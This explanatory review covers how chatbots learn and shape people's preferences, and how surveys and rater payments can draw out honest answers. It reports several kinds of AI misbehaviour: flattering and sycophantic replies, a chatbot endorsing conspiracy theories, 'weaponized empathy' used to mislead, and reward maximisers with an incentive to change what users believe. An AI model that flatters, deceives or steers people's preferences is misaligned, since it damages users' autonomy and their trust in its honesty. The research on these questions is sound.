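| The deepest level reached | 13 of 832 (1.6%) |
| The order of the disclosures | 6 of 832 (0.7%) |

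The effects also persisted after the conversation changed topic. Of 38 differences found just after deep disclosure, 30 were still detectable after four shallow messages, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one conversation, a simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and a portfolio. When the user later mentioned looking for a project's marking guide, the model advised them to stop if the search set off another panic attack. Some people would find this attentive, but others would feel that the chatbot was now treating them mainly as someone who panics.

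Kwok and colleagues used an AI to play characters and other AI models to judge the chatbot's replies. The characters followed a planned sequence of disclosure depths, whatever the chatbot said. The experiment shows that disclosure can change a chatbot's replies, but with this design it could not test whether those replies change what people want or reveal next.

### Self-discovery or persuasion?

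The study by Yun and colleagues, in which an AI inferred people's values from their chats, gives a small example of real people revising their view of themselves. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The AI wrote its explanations in the first person and often in the participant's own style, so they read a little like the participant's own diary.

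One woman had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, and the AI gave it a 2. After reading the explanation, she thought the difference was fair, because she cared a lot about nature but wasn't doing much for it. This looks like self-discovery, since she had noticed something true about her own behaviour, though people can value things they do little about. The man who half agreed that he never thinks about his country's security had less reason to change his mind, since the AI was only interpreting his silence.

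Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. They acknowledge that people influence each other constantly, but argue that human motives such as status, affection and money are familiar enough for us to detect, while a chatbot's objectives are hidden in its training. They add that a chatbot has no reputation to protect. This contrast seems overstated, because con artists hide familiar motives very well, and the company behind a chatbot does have a reputation, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

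They also propose letting users read a chatbot's reasoning to work out its intentions. Results from Williams and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough. When they let their trained models reason privately before replying, the models mostly justified whatever the training had rewarded.

A better test of persuasion would be whether the AI could have convinced the same person of the opposite. Researchers could randomly assign participants to receive either an accurate or a false portrait of their values, with equally fluent explanations drawn from their chats. If people accepted both portraits about equally often, the explanations would be persuading them regardless of whether the portraits were true. Participants in this study didn't accept everything, since they rated answers based on opposite views much lower than answers based on their chats. But the answers based on opposite views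 didn't cite participants' own words as evidence for those views.

It would also help to ask people again after some time away from the chatbot, and to check whether their new self-description fits what they do. Regret is a less reliable sign. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases of people who had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, such as conspiracy theories, and most still held them and expressed no regret.

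### Which version of the person should count?

Even perfect information about how someone's preferences changed would not settle the moral question of which preferences an AI should follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has to override either her earlier preference or her current one.

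In standard reinforcement learning, an AI tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. Each reward, R(s, a, s′), depends on the situation, the AI's action and the next situation. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the total depends on which state of mind is used to calculate the rewards.

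In another of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will make him believe them. He currently rates each showing at −100 but would rate it at +100 once he believed. Doing nothing scores 0, and ten days of conspiracy theories have three possible total scores.

| Whose judgement counts | Total for ten days |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is each day | +800 |
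| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

This choice is implicit in existing systems. A recommender that counts clicks as they happen roughly follows the daily score, which gives it an incentive to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the score at the end, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Using only the starting preferences could trap people, though it seems safer. If Bob was a believer at the start, the AI would try to keep him one. It could also hold Ruth to a wish she tried out on one bad evening. This approach doesn't always prevent unwanted change, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

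OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would solve only part of this problem. Planning further ahead can discourage replies that people soon resent, much as it discourages clickbait that makes people lose trust in a website. But it also gives the AI more time to benefit from changing someone's preferences. In Bob's case, the daily score favours converting him only if the AI plans for more than two days. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case where only one change of mind is possible and it is permanent. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could be without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction over a long enough period will bring about the change.

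A comparison of eight objectives found a serious flaw in each. One objective is to satisfy the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, but then the AI wouldn't help them develop better ones. Another is to satisfy the preferences of a single "correct" version of the person, such as one free of cognitive biases, but somebody has to decide which version is correct.

Their own proposal allows an AI to influence people only when the result is "unambiguously desirable". Every state of mind the person could reach must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as having the AI do nothing:

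total for θ with the AI ≥ total for θ if the AI does nothing, for every θ

Showing Ruth what her treatment would cost without insurance might pass, because she could value knowing the price whichever job she ended up wanting. Praising the studio until she longed for it would fail if the Ruth who puts security first objected. But the rule is very cautious. The two Bobs disagree completely, so the AI would have to do nothing. The rule also gives a veto to every version of a person, including versions that only manipulation could produce.

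### Influence from friends and advisers

Good friends, teachers and therapists also change what people want, and we often thank them for it. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a boy who hates piano practice until a teacher teaches him to love music. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the same mathematics can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so the formula alone can't identify manipulation. They are cautiously optimistic because people help each other through such changes in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

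Affirmation can be part of that help. Some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study credited ChatGPT's warmth with helping them through trauma or isolation, and one compared it to the unconditional acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. Sharma and colleagues instead draw on Rogers to argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI can harm people by substituting its judgement for theirs. They consider deferring to an AI more dangerous without informed consent or adequate safeguards, though not harmful in itself.

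Ruth can consent without knowing the outcome in advance. Someone who starts therapy rarely knows what they will want at the end, but they can agree to the method and stop when they like. A chatbot could meet a similar standard if it told Ruth that it would question her plans, gave her accurate information even when it was unwelcome, and let her see and delete what it had concluded about her. It should also have no incentive to steer her towards one answer. That condition is hard to meet when her approval helps train the system, because the training favours responses that please her, while a good friend will sometimes accept annoying her.

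The comparison with friends also has limits. A friend with poor judgement misleads a few people, whereas ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Ruth can also ask a second friend who doesn't share the first one's habits, but many of the people she asks may be using the same chatbot. It would help if she could check the reasons for the chatbot's advice independently. She can look up the price of her treatment and change her mind about the studio because of what she finds, but she can't look up a claim that she is too brave for a desk job.

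## Can a method of asking make honest answers safe and worthwhile?

A chatbot could avoid changing Ruth's preferences and still learn little about them, because she may not trust the company with information about her debt or illness. Interviewers usually respond to such reluctance by trying to earn people's trust. Other methods depend less on trust. Some limit how much an honest answer can reveal, and others set payments so that people earn the most by answering honestly.

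### Randomised response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, argued that people would answer embarrassing questions more willingly if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. In his method, each person spins a pointer out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it lands on the group they belong to. Bogomolny, in *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question*, describes a simpler version that uses two coins.

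Suppose a company wants to know how many of its users would rather hear praise for their work than accurate criticism. Each user tosses two coins in private. If the first lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they ignore the question and let the second coin determine their answer, saying "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Half the users therefore answer truthfully, and a quarter say "yes" only because of the coins:

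share saying yes = 0.5 × true rate + 0.25

If 40% say yes, the true rate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%.

The company learns much less about any one person. Someone who says "yes" may be following the coins, so the probability that they prefer praise rises from 30% to only 56%. If they say "no", it falls to 12.5%.

The coins make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest answers to a direct question, the margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points. With the coins it is about 6.1 points, and the company would need between four and five times as many people to bring it back to 2.8. Warner gives a similar figure for a pointer that offers the same protection. If half the population belongs to the group, a survey using the pointer would need about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers.

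The loss of precision is worth accepting when enough people would lie if asked directly. If 30% of users prefer praise but a third of them denied it, the company would get an estimate of 20% however many people it asked. The estimate from 1,000 coin-tossers would typically be off by about 3 points instead of 10. But this calculation, like Warner's own comparisons, assumes that everyone follows the coins honestly.

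### Local differential privacy

Computer scientists have a general definition for this kind of protection, called local differential privacy. The word "local" means that the randomness enters before the data leave the person. For any report y and any two true answers x and x′, the method must satisfy:

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. In the two-coin method, people whose true answer is yes say "yes" 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no say "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. One such report can change the odds by a factor of 3 at most, whatever the company believed about Ruth beforehand.

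The protection weakens if she answers the same question repeatedly, flipping new coins each time. If she says "yes" seven times and "no" three times, the odds that her true answer is yes rise by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, which takes the company from 30% to 97% confidence. A chatbot that talks to her every day would have to keep reusing her first randomised answer, or strictly limit how often it asks.

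The method also works for the comparisons that train reward models. If 73% of raters prefer answer A, 61.5% will report preferring it. Training on the raw reports would shrink the estimated Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers from 1 to 0.47, but the company can correct for this exactly, since it chose the odds of a random answer. When feedback is simply missing, the company has to guess how likely different people are to respond.

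### Tests against the truth

Researchers can rarely check whether randomised response makes people more honest, because they seldom know the true answers. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, were able to check survey answers against an official vote count. In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. The researchers later surveyed 2,655 people in 19 counties who had voted in that election and compared their answers with the count.

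In those counties, 65.3% had voted against the amendment, but only 30% of respondents admitted doing so when asked directly. Another 19% refused to answer or said they didn't know. The researchers asked some respondents to toss a coin and say "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted yes. With this method, 13% gave no answer, and the average error across counties fell from about 24 percentage points to 4.

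The improvement is large, but greater privacy may not fully explain it. Someone who followed the instructions could say "no" only if they had voted no, so that answer revealed the vote people were hiding. The two-coin method would have protected both answers. Perhaps respondents didn't notice the problem, or the coin made them feel safer than they were.

Some respondents also seem to have ignored the instructions. In a practice round, Rosenfeld and colleagues asked people to say "yes" if a coin landed heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, yet about 8% said "no". Of those willing to reveal how that coin had landed, 65% said heads. When the researchers allowed for people who said heads without tossing a coin, their estimate of the "no" vote was 54.9%, which was about ten points too low but still closer than the estimate from the direct question.

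Earlier evidence was also favourable overall. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues pooled 6 studies that checked individual answers and 32 that compared randomised response with other methods, and concluded that randomised response produced more valid data. But the comparison studies usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty, although a confusing procedure can also produce admissions from people with nothing to admit.

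Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, found this problem. They had more than 6,000 online workers play a dice game for a $2 bonus, then asked them whether they had cheated. In one version, players predicted a roll in private and reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats, but they could estimate from the laws of chance that about 25% of players had cheated. Only 10% of those cheats admitted it when asked directly. Two forms of randomised response did not significantly improve on this.

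A third form, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the player's mother was born in January or February. Players say only whether their two answers are the same. This method's overall estimate of 15% was closer to the true rate of 25% than the other methods' estimates, but more than half of it came from cheating wrongly attributed to honest players. About 28% of cheats admitted cheating this way, which contributed about 7 percentage points to the estimate (28% of 25%). The method also implied that 10.7% of honest players had cheated, which added about 8 points (10.7% of 75%).

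In the second version of the game, the computer could record each roll. Direct questions gave an accurate cheating rate of about 5%, while the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 points. Höglinger and Jann conclude that none of the indirect methods beat direct questions. Their result may not apply to people with more to lose, because admitting a small lie about a dice game is much less sensitive than admitting a serious debt.

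False admissions also occur outside dice games. *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) cites a study in which the crosswise model produced estimates that 8% of respondents had received an organ transplant and 5% had had Chagas disease, though the true rates were close to zero. Confusion is a likely cause, since *On the comprehensibility and perceived privacy protection of indirect questioning techniques* (Hoffmann, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2017) found that people had more trouble understanding all four indirect methods tested than direct questions.

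An app could toss the coins automatically and prevent most of these mistakes. But Ruth would then have to trust the app to randomise her answer before sending it, whereas she can see for herself how a physical coin lands.

### Group rates and individual advice

Even a perfect version of randomised response would do little for a chatbot advising Ruth. Suppose again that 30% of people who ask about changing careers have serious debts. If the chatbot asked her about debt using the two-coin method, a "yes" would raise the probability that she has serious debts only to 56%, so the chatbot would still be guessing about a fact that could change its advice. Changing the method to make her answer much more informative would remove the protection that might have persuaded her to answer.

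The method is better suited to training a shared model, because the company then needs to know only how common a preference is, not who holds it. If the company learned that many people who ask about new careers have debts they don't mention, it could train the chatbot to explain how debt affects the decision to anyone considering a new career. Ruth would then get the relevant information without having to disclose anything.

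### Promises of confidentiality

A written promise of confidentiality is much easier to understand than a pair of coins. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995), a meta-analysis by Eleanor Singer and colleagues, found that stronger promises improved survey response slightly when the questions were sensitive, but not in general. This makes sense, because people have little need for a promise to protect answers they don't mind sharing.

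Giving people more detail about the risks may not help. *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements* summarises experiments in which people read descriptions of surveys and said whether they would take part, along with a related mail survey. The probability that answers would leak had no apparent effect on people's willingness to take part, but they were less willing when the topic was sensitive or the description spelled out the harm a leak could do. The exact wording of the confidentiality promise made little difference.

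In terms of the privacy calculus, these people responded to the harm, H, but not to the probability of misuse, p. A company that cut the risk of a leak from 10% to 1% and advertised the change might therefore gain few disclosures. A detailed promise could even backfire. If a chatbot told Ruth that her employer would never see her medical information, the promise might remind her how much her employer would like to see it. But these experiments measured only whether people were willing to take part, not whether they answered honestly.

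A promise also protects people only if the company keeps it. The "stranger" chatbot described earlier promised to forget what people said, but the researchers kept logs. If Ruth randomises her answer before sending it, the company never has her true answer and can't leak it or hand it over. This kind of technical enforcement reduces the real risk even if the company later behaves badly.

Ruth may not feel any safer, though. Most users can't inspect an app's code, and a mathematical guarantee may look to them like any other reassurance in a privacy notice. An independent audit could help, but Ruth would then have to trust the auditor.

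### Rewarding answers nobody can check

Privacy gives people less reason to hide the truth, but no reason to think carefully or to resist a lie that benefits them. The strategyproof methods described earlier keep people from gaining by lying to influence an AI. Economists have also tried to reward honesty, which is difficult when nobody can look up the right answer.

One approach, called peer prediction, bases each person's payment on how their report relates to other people's reports. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) traces it to Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser.

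Simply paying people for giving matching answers would not work. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone labelling a photograph who recognises the animal as an Iberian lynx. If she expects everyone else to write "lynx", she will earn more by writing "lynx" too. Someone with an unusual preference would have the same incentive to report a more common one.

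Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this penalty for unusual opinions. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Their answer then earns an information score:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% of people choose an answer and the predicted share was 20%, that answer scores log(1.5), or about 0.41. An answer that 70% choose when the predicted share was 80% scores about −0.13. The rarer answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected.

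Honest answers tend to score well under this rule because people tend to treat their own preferences as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a survey asks Ruth whether she ranks a secure salary above interesting work. She does, and partly for that reason she thinks 30% of people agree. She expects people with the opposite ranking to estimate only 17%. She therefore expects the average prediction across both groups to be about 20%, so her honest answer should score 0.41.

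If she lied, she would choose an answer that she thinks 70% of people will give. She expects the average prediction for that answer to be about 79%, so lying should score −0.12. By the same reasoning, someone who prefers interesting work and estimates that 17% of people put security first should expect to score 0.03 for honesty and −0.10 for lying.

The argument holds only if each person expects the others to answer honestly and the sample is large enough that one answer barely changes the totals. People must also predict like ideal statisticians who start from the same beliefs, so that everyone with the same preference makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, acknowledge that real data are unlikely to meet these conditions and that honesty is not the only stable outcome.

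### Do people respond to the payments?

To test whether the method works anyway, Weaver and Prelec gave people lists of names, products and scientific terms and asked which they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so claiming to recognise them was a sign of exaggeration or carelessness. Some participants could earn money through the truth serum, while others received payments that didn't depend on their scores. The researchers also paid some people in each group extra for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

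| Experiment and incentive to exaggerate | Invented items "recognised" without truth serum | With truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| First, no incentive | 20% | 14% |
| First, 10 cents an item | 42% | 14% |
| Second, no incentive | 24% | 13% |
| Second, 25 cents an item | 55% | 16% |

In the groups with no incentive to exaggerate, the truth serum barely changed how many real items people recognised, so they weren't just saying "no" to everything. In the first experiment, they also spent about a minute longer on the survey, which suggests that some of the improvement came from answering more carefully.

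Participants might simply have believed what the researchers told them. Before the first experiment, those in the truth-serum groups read that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it. In a third experiment, 27 people received the payments without this explanation. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests they were learning from the payments. Overall, though, they claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people in the second experiment who received both the payments and the explanation.

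These results are encouraging, but they concern whether people recognise a brand, which is a matter of fact in a way that preferences often aren't. Some of the results also come from the method's inventor. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence that they improve honesty "limited and generally weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most of the methods are so complicated that researchers have trouble explaining them to participants.

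The payments may also be too small to outweigh a serious reason for hiding something. In the second experiment, each point was worth $1.50. Ruth's expected score is 0.53 points higher if she is honest than if she lies, a difference of about 80 cents. That might stop someone from pretending to know an obscure film, but it probably wouldn't persuade Ruth to reveal an illness she thinks could make her lose her job. The company would also have to link her report to an account to pay her, which might make her more cautious.

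The basic theory assumes that people care about their payment and not about how their answers are used. Lehmann points out that people who also care about the final decision need a different kind of method. A rater who wants a chatbot to favour his political views might give up 80 cents to influence the chatbot.

### Paying the people who train AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these payments to the comparisons used in RLHF. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a scheme in which each rater compares just one pair of responses. The scheme assumes that if response A is generally better liked than response B, a third response, C, should beat B more often than it beats A.

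Suppose a rater prefers A to B and therefore expects C to beat B 62% of the time but to beat A only 38% of the time. The company could pay anyone who chooses A a $1 bonus if a second rater prefers C to B, and charge them $1 if a third prefers C to A. The rater would expect to gain 24 cents by choosing A. The bonus and penalty would be reversed for anyone who chooses B, so the rater would expect to lose 24 cents by lying.

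Chen and colleagues prove that honest answers are each rater's best choice when the others are honest. Among stable outcomes where everyone follows the same strategy, honesty pays the most. Two real-world datasets supported the theory, but existing comparisons can't show how paid raters would behave once they knew the rules.

A different approach rewards raters for being consistent with themselves. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that preference labels usually have no correct answer, because two careful people can prefer different responses. Their model assumes a rater either reads a comparison properly or picks at random. The company measures each rater's consistency and bases a bonus on it.

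A bonus for consistency can either rise steadily with the measured quality or be all-or-nothing. As the company checks more samples, the rising bonus approaches the ideal result faster. Checking four times as many samples cuts the shortfall from the ideal to about a quarter under the rising bonus, but only to a little under half under the all-or-nothing one.

A consistency bonus targets careless raters and could miss dishonest ones. A rater who always chooses the more respectable answer, whatever they privately prefer, would look perfectly reliable. The bonus might also make raters who are sincerely torn between two responses look careless.

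Peer prediction can also score AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model's answer earns a higher score if it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. If the predicted probability of that third answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the score is log(0.75/0.50), or about 0.41. The paper uses these scores to evaluate and train language models. Such training might make a chatbot more truthful, but it would not give Ruth more reason to answer it honestly.

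### Honest answers without a preference

Each of these methods gives people a reason to reveal a preference that they already have.

| Method | Withheld preferences | Misreported preferences | Preferences not yet formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Can help estimate how common a preference is | Can reduce lies told from shame or fear, but not lies told to influence the AI | No help |
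| Promise of confidentiality | Helps a little on sensitive subjects | May reduce fear of exposure | No help |
| Payment for truthful answers | Can help if the payment outweighs the reason for silence | Can help if people care more about the payment than about how the AI uses their answers | May encourage more thought, but can't supply a preference |

The last column matters because many people who train AI may have no settled view on the questions they answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without holding a real opinion or make one up on the spot, especially on questions about values. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

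Removing those raters may not show more accurately what people want. Some may have been careless, but others may have found the question difficult for good reasons. Developers who discard all of them could learn mainly from people who decide quickly.

Better privacy would not correct this problem either. Suppose 60% of raters have a settled preference and four in five of them favour answer A, while the other 40% choose at random. In total, 68% will choose A. The two-coin method could recover that 68% accurately, but it couldn't show that 20 of those percentage points came from people with no preference.

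Ruth may be in the same position if she hasn't decided between security and the studio. A payment might persuade her to think for another minute, but she would also need to find out what her treatment costs without insurance and what designers at the studio do all day.

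## How can an AI help people work out what they want?

If Ruth has not yet formed a preference, an AI could ask questions that make her notice what matters to her. But the wording of a question can also determine the answer, as psychologists have known since the early 1970s.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, each pays about $3.95. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. In the first experiment, 73% of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount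 they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds.

Both answers were presumably honest, but they imply opposite rankings, so an AI would learn a different preference depending on which question the developer used. Ruth might think about the work if a chatbot asked which job she would choose, but she would think about money if it asked how large a pay cut she would accept. Nobody would value a $5 prize above a $500 one because of the wording. The wording matters most when the options are almost equally good, as the two bets were, or unfamiliar, as a design studio is to Ruth, who has never worked in one.

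### Clicks and endorsements

Developers can avoid the wording problem by watching what people do, but people don't always endorse their own behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter ranked posts by how likely each user was to reply, share or linger. For 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

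Overall, users rated the posts that Twitter's ranking selected slightly higher than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political posts it selected slightly lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those posts were much angrier. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so a system that learned preferences from time spent would have treated the angry political posts as something users wanted, despite the lower ratings.

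Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's posts by what the user said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and hostile. It had fewer attacks on the user's own political side, but about as many on the other side. A quick verdict on twenty posts may be no more considered than a click, and some users might decide on reflection that they ought to hear from their opponents.

### Recognising a considered preference

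Nobody can directly observe whether a person would keep a preference after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over, but three tests provide evidence. Ruth could read the AI's account of her wishes a few weeks later and say whether she still agreed with it. She could answer the same question twice, some time apart, to show whether her answer was stable. Or the AI could predict what she would choose once she knew the price of her treatment and had spent a day at the studio.

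Asking twice can solve a problem that randomised response could not. In the earlier example, 60% of raters had a settled preference and 40% chose at random, and 68% in total chose answer A. Suppose the company repeats the question a month later. Everyone with a settled preference gives the same answer again, and half of the others do so by chance, so 80% of raters repeat their answer. The company can work backwards from that figure:

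share with a settled preference = 2 × share who repeat their answer − 1

This gives 60% with a settled preference. The other 40% choose at random, so they contributed 20 of the 68 percentage points for A. The remaining 48 points came from people with a settled preference, four in five of whom favour A. The formula assumes that people without a preference choose afresh each time with even odds. If they repeat a remembered answer or lean the same way twice, the company will count them as settled.

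All three tests can mislead. People may endorse a description only because it is vague and pleasant, like some of the random answers in Yun and colleagues' study. Ruth's answer could be stable because she has never examined it. Her informed choice would be the best evidence, but the AI would have to wait for it, and she may leave her firm only once.

### Letting the AI ask the questions

People often have trouble describing what they want because they can't foresee every case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model ask people questions about their preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation. For example, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. A model can ask which, then base its next question on the answer.

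The researchers recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes on one of three tasks: saying which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. For some participants, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

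Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the improvement on the moral task was not statistically significant. Overall, GPT-4's questions did better than written paragraphs in six of the ten comparisons. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. The study had only 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and task, so it is better evidence that the approach can work than of which type of question works best.

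One participant's paragraph shows why concrete cases help. The participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". They had written the rule before seeing the cases it would apply to. Ruth might likewise say that she would never give up her insurance, then hesitate when the chatbot describes a studio job that pays $20,000 more. She and the chatbot would both learn from her hesitation that the rule was too simple.

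Participants saw the new cases soon after the questions and received no new information in between. Li and colleagues therefore showed that a model can predict people's current judgements, which may differ from the ones they would reach after more thought.

### Asking what lies behind a view

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used moral graph elicitation to try to draw out more considered views. Each participant chose a difficult message that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 how the chatbot should respond. If a participant gave a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about choices in the participant's own life and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could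 edit until it seemed right. In total, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

Next, participants read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another. They said whether that person had become wiser. When most voters said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows made up the moral graph.

They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than one from a value that few people endorse. Suppose voters judge that honesty is wiser than politeness, and that tact is wiser than honesty. Tact then ranks higher because voters judged honesty wiser than politeness, even if nobody compared tact with politeness.

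The researchers tested the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans, who took about 15 minutes each. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of its ranking as more votes came in, although nobody had given these women's views extra weight. This is a promising case of relevant experience influencing the result, but one case doesn't establish a general pattern.

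The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a story with the change reversed. If most people in both groups thought the character had become wiser, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

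The method may also replace a person's view instead of uncovering what lies behind it. One participant wrote that the girl "would be committing murder". That person's card joined a religious branch of the graph, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". The researchers see this as progress from ideology towards personal values, and participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as anyone else. But the original objection was about the unborn child, while the winning value is about the girl's own faith and conscience. People can hold a moral rule after years of reflection, and a method that treats rules as slogans may leave out their view.

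### Deliberating in groups

An individual interview may be enough for Ruth's career, but people have to decide together how a chatbot should treat everyone. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for shared decisions like this. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then talk in moderated small groups, question experts from different sides and take the survey again. They don't have to reach a consensus.

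In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group that did not attend answered the same surveys. Attendees changed their views considerably, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. About a year later, the attendees' voting intentions still differed from the control group's, so the weekend seems to have had some lasting effect.

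A deliberative poll gives people information and time to reflect, which few other methods do. But it is expensive, and participants may change their minds because of the facts, the experts or the social pressure of a friendly group. Researchers can't separate these causes by comparing participants with a control group that stays at home.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cheaper form of group deliberation, mediated by an AI, which they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised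 it.

The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and a professional might have done better. The AI also worked only with the opinions people brought and did not check them against facts, so a group that shared a false belief could agree on a well-written statement of it. Agreement may therefore help a group set a common policy, but it may not show what each member would want on reflection.

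### Interviews with tens of thousands of people

Most surveys of what people want from AI don't require much thought. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and others wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Raters who only pick the better of two responses can't explain what they mean by truthfulness or say which behaviours should be defaults.

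The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" preferences. A survey form doesn't allow follow-up questions, such as asking someone who wants truthfulness what the AI should do when experts disagree. A human interviewer could ask them, but interviewing thousands of people would be very expensive.

Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer for this purpose, a version of Claude that conducts 10- to 15-minute interviews and helps researchers analyse them. In its first test, it asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work. Of these, 65% said they used AI mainly for augmentation, working on a task together with it, and 35% mainly for automation, having it do the task for them. Anthropic's records of Claude use showed a more even split, with 47% of tasks involving augmentation and 49% automation.

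The interview figures could differ from the records even if everyone described their work accurately, because the interview figures count people and the records count tasks. The two sources cover different people, and some interviewees may have used other companies' AI. People may also rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, which the records would miss. Interviewees may still have exaggerated their own contribution, and they had a reason to, since 69% of the general workforce sample mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work.

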